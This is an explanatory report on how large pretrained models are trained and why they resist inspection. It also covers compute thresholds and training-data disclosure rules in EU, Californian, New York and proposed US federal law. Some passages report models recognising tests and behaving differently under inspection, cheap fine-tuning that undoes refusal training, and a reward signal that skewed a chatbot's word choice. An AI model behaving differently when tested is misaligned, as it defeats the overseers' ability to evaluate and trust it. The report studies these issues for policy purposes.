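# Regulating large pretrained AI models that are opaque, hard to control and trained on vast data

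## How large pretrained models are made, and why they resist inspection and control

A large pretrained model is a neural network that a developer trains on a very large, general body of data, called its corpus, before adapting it to particular uses. The corpus may contain text, computer code, images or sound. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models, and one model often serves all three. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, named them "foundation models" and warned that defects in one model pass to the applications built on it. The corresponding term in the European Union's AI Act is "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Act calls the developer the "provider".

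Regulators can usually find out what an ordinary product contains, examine its design and order the maker to repair a fault. All of this is hard with a pretrained model, partly because companies keep secrets and partly because of how they make the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, release and later monitoring. Pretraining gives the model its broad knowledge, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent and shapes its behavior.

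### Pretraining

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, the units in which a model takes in and produces text. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. Training consists of repeating these two steps trillions of times.

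The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. Take the text "Snow fell overnight" and treat each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.01 as an opening word, "fell" 0.2 after "Snow", and "overnight" 0.5 after "Snow fell". Then

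L = −(ln 0.01 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.5) / 3 = (4.61 + 1.61 + 0.69) / 3 = 2.30

A model that chose blindly among ten equally likely words each time would have a loss of 2.30. If training raises the probability of "overnight" to 0.8, the loss falls to 2.15. The formula has no term for truth, legality or safety. Learning a correct rule of grammar lowers the loss, and so does learning to reproduce a private telephone number, which is how memorisation happens.

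The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training. For each weight w, the software calculates how the loss would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the rule is w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Beam, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, has 501.3 billion weights. Figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) imply about one round of adjustments per 50 million tokens at the start of the run. At that rate, the full 23.8 trillion tokens would have taken about 470,000 rounds.

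Most leading models share a design known as the transformer, whose distinctive part is the attention step. To continue "The bridge closed after engineers found cracks in its", a model needs information about "bridge", seven words back, more than it needs "found". Attention supplies it. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

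share of token j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The network then multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results and passes on the sum. Beam has 52 layers, each with 48 sets of queries, so it uses close to 2,500 such patterns of attention to produce each token. Anyone with the weights can print out all of these numbers, but interpreting them is much harder.

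### Why developers collect so widely

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per token for each weight in use. Only 23.4 billion of Beam's weights take part in processing any one token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining. Reflection's engineers fitted the curve

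L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to a series of smaller models. C is the compute, b is a negative number and c is a floor that more compute cannot lower. The relation held across four orders of magnitude, and the full-sized model's loss came out where the curve had put it.

The shape of the curve explains why developers want so much data. With an exponent of −0.05, chosen here for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 per cent of the remaining loss above the floor, so each further gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. Developers can use the compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. They generally do both, because a large network trained on a small corpus gains little more from many repetitions of the same pages.

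In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, which is a little under 10 billion tokens at 0.24 tokens per byte, the approximation for prose in *What Survives a Loop?* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens. That is more than 3,000 times as many as GPT-2, about seven years later.

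Developers who need this much text can't be very selective. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) observed in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that developers must often rely on whatever is openly available on the internet, which "can hardly be considered perfect" in quality. Some kinds of text are scarce even there. Only 13.7 trillion of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens are unique, and the model trained on its code an average of 2.3 times and on its scientific and technical material 2.1 times. Alibaba's engineers used an earlier model to extract text from PDF documents, and had other models write trillions of tokens of textbooks, exercises and code.

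The curve predicts only average loss, so a developer can estimate before a training run how well the model will predict text, but not which abilities it will gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. This is a weakness of any rule that uses training compute as a stand-in for danger.

### A corpus that nobody can read

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* puts the pretraining corpus at about 36 trillion tokens. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, and 250 words a minute is an ordinary reading speed. For one person reading eight hours a day, every day of the year:

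- 36 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 27 trillion words
- 250 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours = 120,000 words a day
- 27 trillion ÷ 120,000 = 225 million days, or about 616,000 years

The figure is rough because Qwen3's corpus covers 119 languages and dialects as well as code, where a token can hold more or less than it does in English prose. Token counts also depend on the vocabulary each developer uses. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would come to more than 15 trillion with the vocabularies of comparable models. But even an error of a half would make no practical difference, because ten thousand full-time readers would still need about sixty years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

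Skimming the training data would also take too long. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies. At one second per document, eight hours a day, a single reviewer would need about 9,200 years. The company therefore used software to sort the documents, and checked its filters against scores that another model gave to a random sample of a few thousand documents in each subject area. Sampling is a sound way to learn what is common in a corpus but is nearly useless for finding a particular document, since a sample of 10,000 out of 97 billion has about one chance in ten million of including it.

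### Behaviour that no programmer wrote

A programmer who wants to know why a conventional program refused a loan can look for the line of code that refuses loans, but a pretrained model has no such line. Its developers write the training code, choose the data and fix the general design, and the adjustments described above determine the rest. The resulting model may rely on patterns that nobody intended it to use. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background.

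Engineers make even their own design choices largely by trial. Reflection tested every proposed change to Beam's design or data mixture on a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active weights. It adopted a change if the models reached the same loss with reliably less compute, and if stability and later test results did not suffer. This is good experimental practice, but it produces a record of what worked rather than a design file that states each component's function.

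During post-training, developers write down how they want the model to behave, but the text does not become a rule inside the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and trains it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, people or software score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Beam produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. All these methods adjust the same billions of weights, and a goal such as "be playful" affects those weights only through a pattern in the scores.

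OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of what can go wrong. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality that the company had trained with a reward for playful language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets its researchers audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing either word than to answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". Use of the words also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers given with the personality switched off, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI suspects that some of the model's own answers containing these words then went into later training data.

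The habit of mentioning goblins did no harm, but OpenAI's staff took several months to get from the first complaints to the cause, even though they had the weights, the training data, the reward scores and the usage records. They could trace the habit only because a single odd word is easy to count. A slight bias in medical or financial advice would leave no such marker.

Controllability is how reliably developers and users can make a model behave as specified and stay within limits. For the reasons above, it is measured in percentages. On Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The company had earlier given a smaller model the same safety training. Mistaken refusals fell by 48.7 per cent between the model with 100 billion weights and the one with 501 billion, so the same training produced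 markedly different behaviour at a different size.

### Secrecy and opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing why a model behaves as it does. Some of it is secrecy, as when a developer does not disclose which data sources it used, how it filtered them or what its tests showed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if trade-secret protection did not prevent access. A legislature could remove this obstacle by statute.

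Developers of large models are disclosing less about how they make them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers yearly, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the worst areas. Publishing a model's weights does not ensure openness about its training. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria to the pretraining of 41 models whose weights anyone can download. The 27 released without substantial access to training data and code met 5.2 criteria on average, and none met more than ten. In 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor, the newer one scored lower in eleven and higher in six. The scoring is strict, and a criterion can score zero despite partial disclosure, but the same standard applied to old and new releases, so strictness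 does not explain the decline.

The remaining opacity comes from the model itself. Tran argues that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output, because the relation between input and output is spread across too many interacting numbers to reduce to a simple causal account. A court could order a company to hand over 501 billion weights and still not learn why the model produced an output. A model's predictions can be reproduced, however, and Tran goes too far in saying they can't. DeepSeek built its software so that the same computation gives identical results down to the last bit, in training and in use. With such software, investigators can replay an incident exactly if the developer has kept the inputs and settings, but the replay won't explain why the model behaved as it did. Interpretability research tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal workings,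 and progress there could reduce this opacity over time, which disclosure orders cannot do.

The most capable models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. Rost contends that transparency is then no longer the right remedy, since inspectors may be looking at behavior produced for the inspection. The argument rests on six governance arrangements that one author rated, and Rost concedes that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions.

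The two sorts of opacity call for different legal tools. If a statute requires a full explanation of each output, developers will supply plausible stories, because they do not have the real explanation. A regulator who accepts "nobody understands these systems" as an answer to a question about data sources lets a company present a business decision to withhold information as a technical limitation.

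### Where product regulation stops fitting

Duties placed only on companies that use a pretrained model do not reach the source of many faults, because those companies cannot examine the corpus, cannot read the weights and did not run the post-training. Even so, many of the lawyers who first considered these models doubted that the model was the right thing to regulate. In April 2023, while the European Parliament was still debating the AI Act, Hacker and colleagues argued that the law should generally apply to concrete high-risk applications rather than to the pretrained model. The same model might design sportswear for a manufacturer and write a child's birthday invitation for a parent, and they thought that making its developer foresee and reduce the risks of every imaginable use was "both prohibitive and unnecessary". Their point about the breadth of uses was fair. They also accepted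 that duties on users alone were not enough to prevent discrimination, and wanted developers to deal with bias in the training data. The final AI Act goes further and places duties on the providers of general-purpose models too.

Even when the law covers the developer, the usual regulatory methods do not work. Food and chemicals rules rely on a list of ingredients. A developer can list its data sources but can hardly list what each one contains, and the sources are increasingly second-hand. About 70 per cent of the Motif 3 corpus comes from ready-made collections in the Nemotron series. Reflection bought web data from outside providers, and Qwen3 was trained partly on the output of older Qwen models, whose corpora nobody had read either.

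Inspecting a model's design works little better. Rost reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with machine learning by early 2025. Most were narrow systems with fixed algorithms that reviewers could examine, and none was generative. Tran finds encouragement in medicines, which regulators approve on the basis of trials, phased release and later surveillance without fully understanding why they work. The comparison supports regulating models before they are understood, but it has limits. A drug has a fixed composition and an approved use, so a trial can resemble the conditions of treatment, whereas people use a general-purpose model in ways that no trial included.

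A car maker can replace a bad brake valve without changing the steering, but a developer that finds bad behavior in a model has to train it further, which shifts weights that also serve other purposes, or add written instructions and filters around it. OpenAI used both approaches on the goblins. It dropped the reward, filtered the creatures out of its training data and withdrew the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still picked up the habit, so OpenAI used the model's standing instructions for coding work to tell it to avoid the subject. OpenAI could do this on its own servers, but a developer that has released a model's weights for download cannot recall them, and people can keep running copies with the fault for as long as they like.

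## Choosing what to regulate and which models to cover

Legislators can regulate the training data, the pretrained model, the finished product or its use. The AI Act calls the finished product an "AI system", meaning a model plus the instructions, filters and tools around it. To curb fake nude pictures of real people, for example, a developer can keep sexual images out of the training data or train the model to refuse such requests, the company selling an app can check each picture before the customer sees it, and prosecutors can pursue the person who requested it.

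The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, addresses these pictures mainly by regulating AI products and their use. A provider breaks the new ban by selling a system intended to make the pictures, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that uses such a system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the pictures. Developers may still build models that can make them, although the regulation mentions data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards.

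### Uses or models

The case for regulating uses is that harm depends on context. A model that misjudges how well two texts match will annoy a reader searching a library catalogue, but people may miss out on jobs if an employer uses it to sort applications. Authorities that police hiring or lending already know how to recognise unfair treatment and have laws to apply. Hacker and colleagues pointed out that discrimination and data protection law cover these models whatever the technology, and may regulate them better than AI-specific rules do. They also showed that a law aimed at the technology can cover too much. The Council's 2022 draft of the AI Act defined general-purpose systems so loosely that any simple image or speech recogniser seemed to qualify.

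Much of the final Act follows this approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The next level covers high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan.

One argument for regulating models is that a fault in one model can spread to many products. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on a model that gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. Regulators of uses would have to find the fault repeatedly in different industries, and each company could do little more than mask it, whereas the developer could fix it once by retraining the model. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called for scrutiny of data and design choices during development and warned that the label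 "general purpose" was becoming a loophole. Ten industry associations had argued in September 2022 against any legal liability for developers of general-purpose models. Their standard example was a lone programmer who publishes a free document-reading tool and cannot foresee how others will use it.

AI Now answered that only a handful of very rich companies could afford to build large models. More companies can do so now, but a size threshold exempts the lone programmer anyway, as the arithmetic below shows. Each side is right about the faults it has in mind. A developer cannot judge whether a bank's lending policy is fair, and the bank cannot retrain the model, so it makes sense to give each the duties it can carry out.

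Duties on training data apply at the earliest stage of a model's development. But nobody can tell from a document what a model will learn from it, so these duties are better at protecting people with a stake in the data, such as authors and patients, than at controlling how a model behaves.

### Why regulators count training compute

Ideally, a law regulating AI models would name the dangerous abilities and cover any model that has them, but nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, and tests come only after the developer has paid for most of the training. Training compute is known earlier because a developer has to book chips and electricity for a planned number of operations. The developer can therefore tell in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, and a regulator can check the developer's figure against the bills.

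Written as a formula, the rule of thumb from the previous section is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two steps of training. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four.

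For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a model with 400 billion weights on the same corpus would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and so should face extra duties. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. The smaller model is below both thresholds, though training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the European one. The larger model is at 3.6 times the European threshold and 36 per cent of the Californian one. The programmer's tool might use a model with one billion weights, which would need 9 × 10²² FLOP for the same corpus and fall below every threshold in both laws.

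N must include only the weights used to process a given token. A regulator who counted all of Beam's weights would get 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and place the model in the wrong tier.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models list a hardware-based estimate of training compute alongside the one based on the model's architecture. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity that did useful work. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for sixty days, would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer's two estimates differ widely, the regulator can ask the developer why.

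### How the count goes wrong

Training compute measures the effort that goes into a model, and as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer in 2026 could use 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. The law would then put the newer model in a lower tier, even though the two were equally capable.

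As developers use more computing power for training, ordinary models are also crossing the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year, but as of April the Commission had not committed to an update. No single figure can solve both problems, because a higher threshold would exempt more large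 but unremarkable models and also more capable models trained with less computing power.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes training compute a weaker guide to a model's ability. Training a student model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of its teacher's text takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eightieth of the EU threshold. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although much of the student's ability comes from the teacher.

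The formula 6ND also leaves out training done after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, if D counts only the pretraining corpus. Lawmakers can fix this by defining training compute to include the developer's later training, as both the AI Act and California's law do. Neither law counts the compute a model uses while answering. If a company lets its model write ten times as much reasoning before each answer, the model may solve harder problems while its recorded training compute stays the same.

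Other companies can also change a model once they have its weights. Under the AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-weight model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than was used to train the smaller model. The rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adaptations from providers' obligations, but such adaptations can be harmful. Fine-tuning the larger model on ten million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute originally used to train it, and a run of that size can undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

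### Capability, users and company size

A capability threshold comes closest to the underlying concern. It might cover any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever the model cost to train. But someone must test every candidate model to find out whether the law applies, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to test thoroughly. The results are also less certain for models that can recognise a test, because they may behave differently during it.

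A model's user count measures how far a fault would spread, so it is a useful criterion for harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice. But the count isn't known until after release, it is zero for a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, and no one can count the users of a model whose weights anyone can download.

Company size is the easiest criterion to check, because accountants already audit revenue, and it protects start-ups from paperwork they cannot afford. But it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, so a size threshold could miss a dangerous model trained by a small company and cover a harmless one trained by a giant retailer.

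*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure as well as updating the number. Compute is most defensible as a first filter for deciding which models need testing. It is a poor basis for concluding that a model is dangerous, and an even weaker one for concluding that it is safe.

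### The EU's two tiers and their timetable

Under the AI Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

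Providers in the upper tier must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include threats to safety and fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this tier, but the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also put a model that is below the threshold in the upper tier, on grounds such as its test results or its number of business users. This allows the Act to cover efficient and distilled models, though it depends on officials noticing them.

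The 2026 amendments left the Act with these main dates:

- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans on particular practices took effect.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: those duties became enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.
- 2 December 2026: the ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect. This was also the deadline for marking the output of generative systems that were on the market before August.
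- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring begin.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin.

The rules for recruitment and credit were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them by sixteen months because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. As a result, the EU began enforcing its duties on models well before most of its duties on high-risk uses, the reverse of what Hacker and colleagues had recommended. The delay also weakens the claim that regulating uses is simpler. Existing law may already cover an AI recruiter, but new use-based rules need standards and inspectors for each field.

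### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that adapts another developer's model is covered only if its own computing exceeds the threshold. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold therefore has fewer duties, and a company with high revenue but only smaller models is not covered.

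The law's safety provisions also cover only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They don't cover a model that discriminates against older job applicants, however much compute was used to train it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

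New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. The amendments replaced a test based on training cost with one based on company size, which is simpler to apply but has less to do with the model.

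Federal law could override both statutes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the question of whether to override state laws went back to Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The distinction between models and uses would then determine what states can regulate. They would lose their say over how companies build models but could presumably still regulate an employer or a hospital that uses one.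 PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft does not directly cover most such businesses. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Obernolte introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules and vary developers' duties with their size. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would cover the most capable models, require their developers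 to design against catastrophic risks and override state AI laws. It would also let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which matters a great deal if the law is to cover models based on their capabilities. SB 53 will remain in force and the RAISE Act will take effect in January unless Congress passes one of these bills or a court intervenes.

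## Requiring a public account of the training data

California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. The EU requirement comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act and applies to general-purpose models, including open-source ones. Supporters of such laws hoped that authors would learn whether a developer had used their work, that employees would learn what data was used to train the software that employers used to evaluate them, and that buyers could avoid models trained on little data from their field.

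Researchers also want the information because a model trained on the questions in a published test can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. AI researchers told a US appeals court in July that undisclosed training data can conceal this problem, along with personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

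### Levels of disclosure

The value of a disclosure depends on what the developer hands over. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish describing the data from giving access to it, and divide each into levels. To see how much the levels differ, suppose an illustrator put a drawing of a heron on a portfolio website in March 2023 and now wants to know whether a particular image model trained on it.

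A description of the datasets covers what kinds of data the developer used, how much, from which sources and how it cleaned them. If the developer collected public images from the web between 2019 and 2024, the heron picture may be among them, but so may billions of others. If it stopped collecting in 2022, the heron picture was not used, provided the statement is accurate and complete. A description can therefore rule a work out, but it can hardly ever show that a work was used. Preparing one takes some staff time and gives rivals a few hints.

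**Description of the supply chain.** The developer also states who collected the data, which vendors supplied it, under what licences and contracts, whether people consented, and who labelled it and for what pay. This helps the illustrator only if the drawing reached the developer through a known channel, such as a picture agency that licensed its whole catalogue. It matters more to data workers, since no one can work out their pay from a model's answers. The developer may have to reveal commercial terms that its suppliers regard as confidential.

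In a **membership query**, someone submits a work and the developer answers whether it is in the corpus. This is the first level at which the illustrator can confirm that a work was included. The developer has to build and maintain an index of the whole corpus and decide what counts as a match, because the copy in the corpus may be smaller, cropped or in another file format. A rival could also map the corpus by sending enough queries. According to Shen and colleagues, no current law requires membership access, although it is the least a person needs to find out whether a developer used their data.

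Some makers of open datasets have voluntarily let the public search them. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 survey, describes an index that let people find every picture matching a description in LAION, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION contained captions and web links, and developers had to download the pictures themselves. A match therefore showed that a picture was available to anyone training on LAION, but a particular developer might have found the link dead or filtered the picture out. A search can show conclusively whether a picture was used only if it covers the data that went into the training run.

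**Samples.** An auditor who receives a random sample of 10,000 items can estimate any category's share of the corpus to within about one percentage point, 95 times out of 100. The auditor could use such a sample to tell whether photographs of older people are scarce, for example. A sample doesn't help the illustrator, because it will almost certainly miss the heron. The developer must draw the sample at random, since it could easily choose items that make the corpus look better than it is.

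**Full access.** With the whole corpus, the illustrator's experts could search for altered copies and check the developer's answers to membership queries. This level burdens the developer most, because it removes any advantage that its choice of data gave it, and publishing the corpus could itself infringe copyright and expose private information. Restricted access avoids some of these problems. Hugging Face describes ROOTS, a large text corpus that researchers could obtain on request for particular projects, and The Stack, a collection of code whose users had to keep their copies up to date so that people's removal requests took effect. American judges have also let authors who sued OpenAI inspect its training data, but the illustrator would have to sue to get the same access.

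### California's twelve topics and the EU template

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially updated them since 1 January 2022. It has no size threshold. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law also has no general exemption for open-weight releases and that retraining or fine-tuning can count as a substantial update. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and those used solely for national defence if they are available only to federal bodies.

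California's law requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists them. The European Commission published a template for the EU summary in July 2025. The table lists the twelve topics beside the closest items in that template.

| AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the developer's web crawlers, and a list of the most heavily scraped domains |
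| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | No matching item |
| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges | Size band for each kind of data, such as text or images |
| 4. Types of data points | Types of content |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Measures to respect copyright holders' opt-outs |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders or obtained private datasets from others |
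| 7. Whether they include personal information | Whether it used data from users of its products |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No matching item |
| 9. Cleaning and other processing, and the reasons for it | Measures to remove illegal content |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | Period of web crawling and date of the latest data |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | No matching item |
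| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Whether it used synthetic data, and which models produced it |

California's list is longer, but the EU template is more useful to the illustrator because it includes a list of domains. A developer must name the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. If the heron was on a big art-sharing platform, the platform will probably be named, and the illustrator will know that the developer took a lot from it. A personal website with forty drawings will probably fall in the other 90 per cent. Even when a domain is named, the list does not show which of its pages the developer used.

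The EU template also gives every developer the same form. AB 2013 requires only that the information appear somewhere on the developer's website, which makes companies' answers hard to compare. Shen and colleagues point to California's privacy notices, which also had no standard form and were called "functionally useless" by critics. California's law goes further on older models, though. Models on the European market before August 2025 need no EU summary until August 2027, whereas AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, even for models that few people still use, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* points out.

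AB 2013 became vaguer as it went through the legislature. Shen and colleagues traced its drafts from January 2024. After opponents complained of unclear definitions and weak protection for trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary". They later allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers and narrowed the bill from AI to generative AI. Meanwhile, the bill's list of purposes grew. The Assembly's privacy committee wanted to inform buyers, and the California Labor Federation, which represents unions, supported the bill because employers might use AI to assess staff and job applicants. The final text requires less information than the first draft, but it is meant to serve several purposes instead of one.

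### What the companies have published

OpenAI's California summary is a short document that describes all the company's systems together. It lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, it dates the start of data collection to around 2018. The heron was publicly available and appeared after 2018, so the illustrator cannot use the summary to rule out that any OpenAI model was trained on it.

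Google's statement is about as brief and covers its generative AI in products ranging from advertising to phones and YouTube. Google concedes that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail of these three, according to Shen and colleagues, and tried to answer every item, including how it acquired and processed its data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, published a summary even though it was suing to overturn the law. Popular AI reports that this summary also describes the data in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

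Shen and colleagues examined summaries from three large companies soon after the deadline and concluded that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Their findings may not hold for smaller developers, but all three companies had enough lawyers and staff to give a fuller answer. One reason they held back, according to Orr (2026) in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, is that copyright lawsuits have made it risky to be open about training data.

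Developers scored low on training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Orr singles out how they acquire data and what its characteristics are. The index's first edition, in 2023, had ten indicators on data, including its size, sources, processing and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. The index lets readers compare companies over time, but Shen and colleagues object that it does not show what meeting each indicator would achieve. For example, a developer could gain a point for revealing the size of its corpus without helping an illustrator whose work may be in it.

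### Checking a summary against the model

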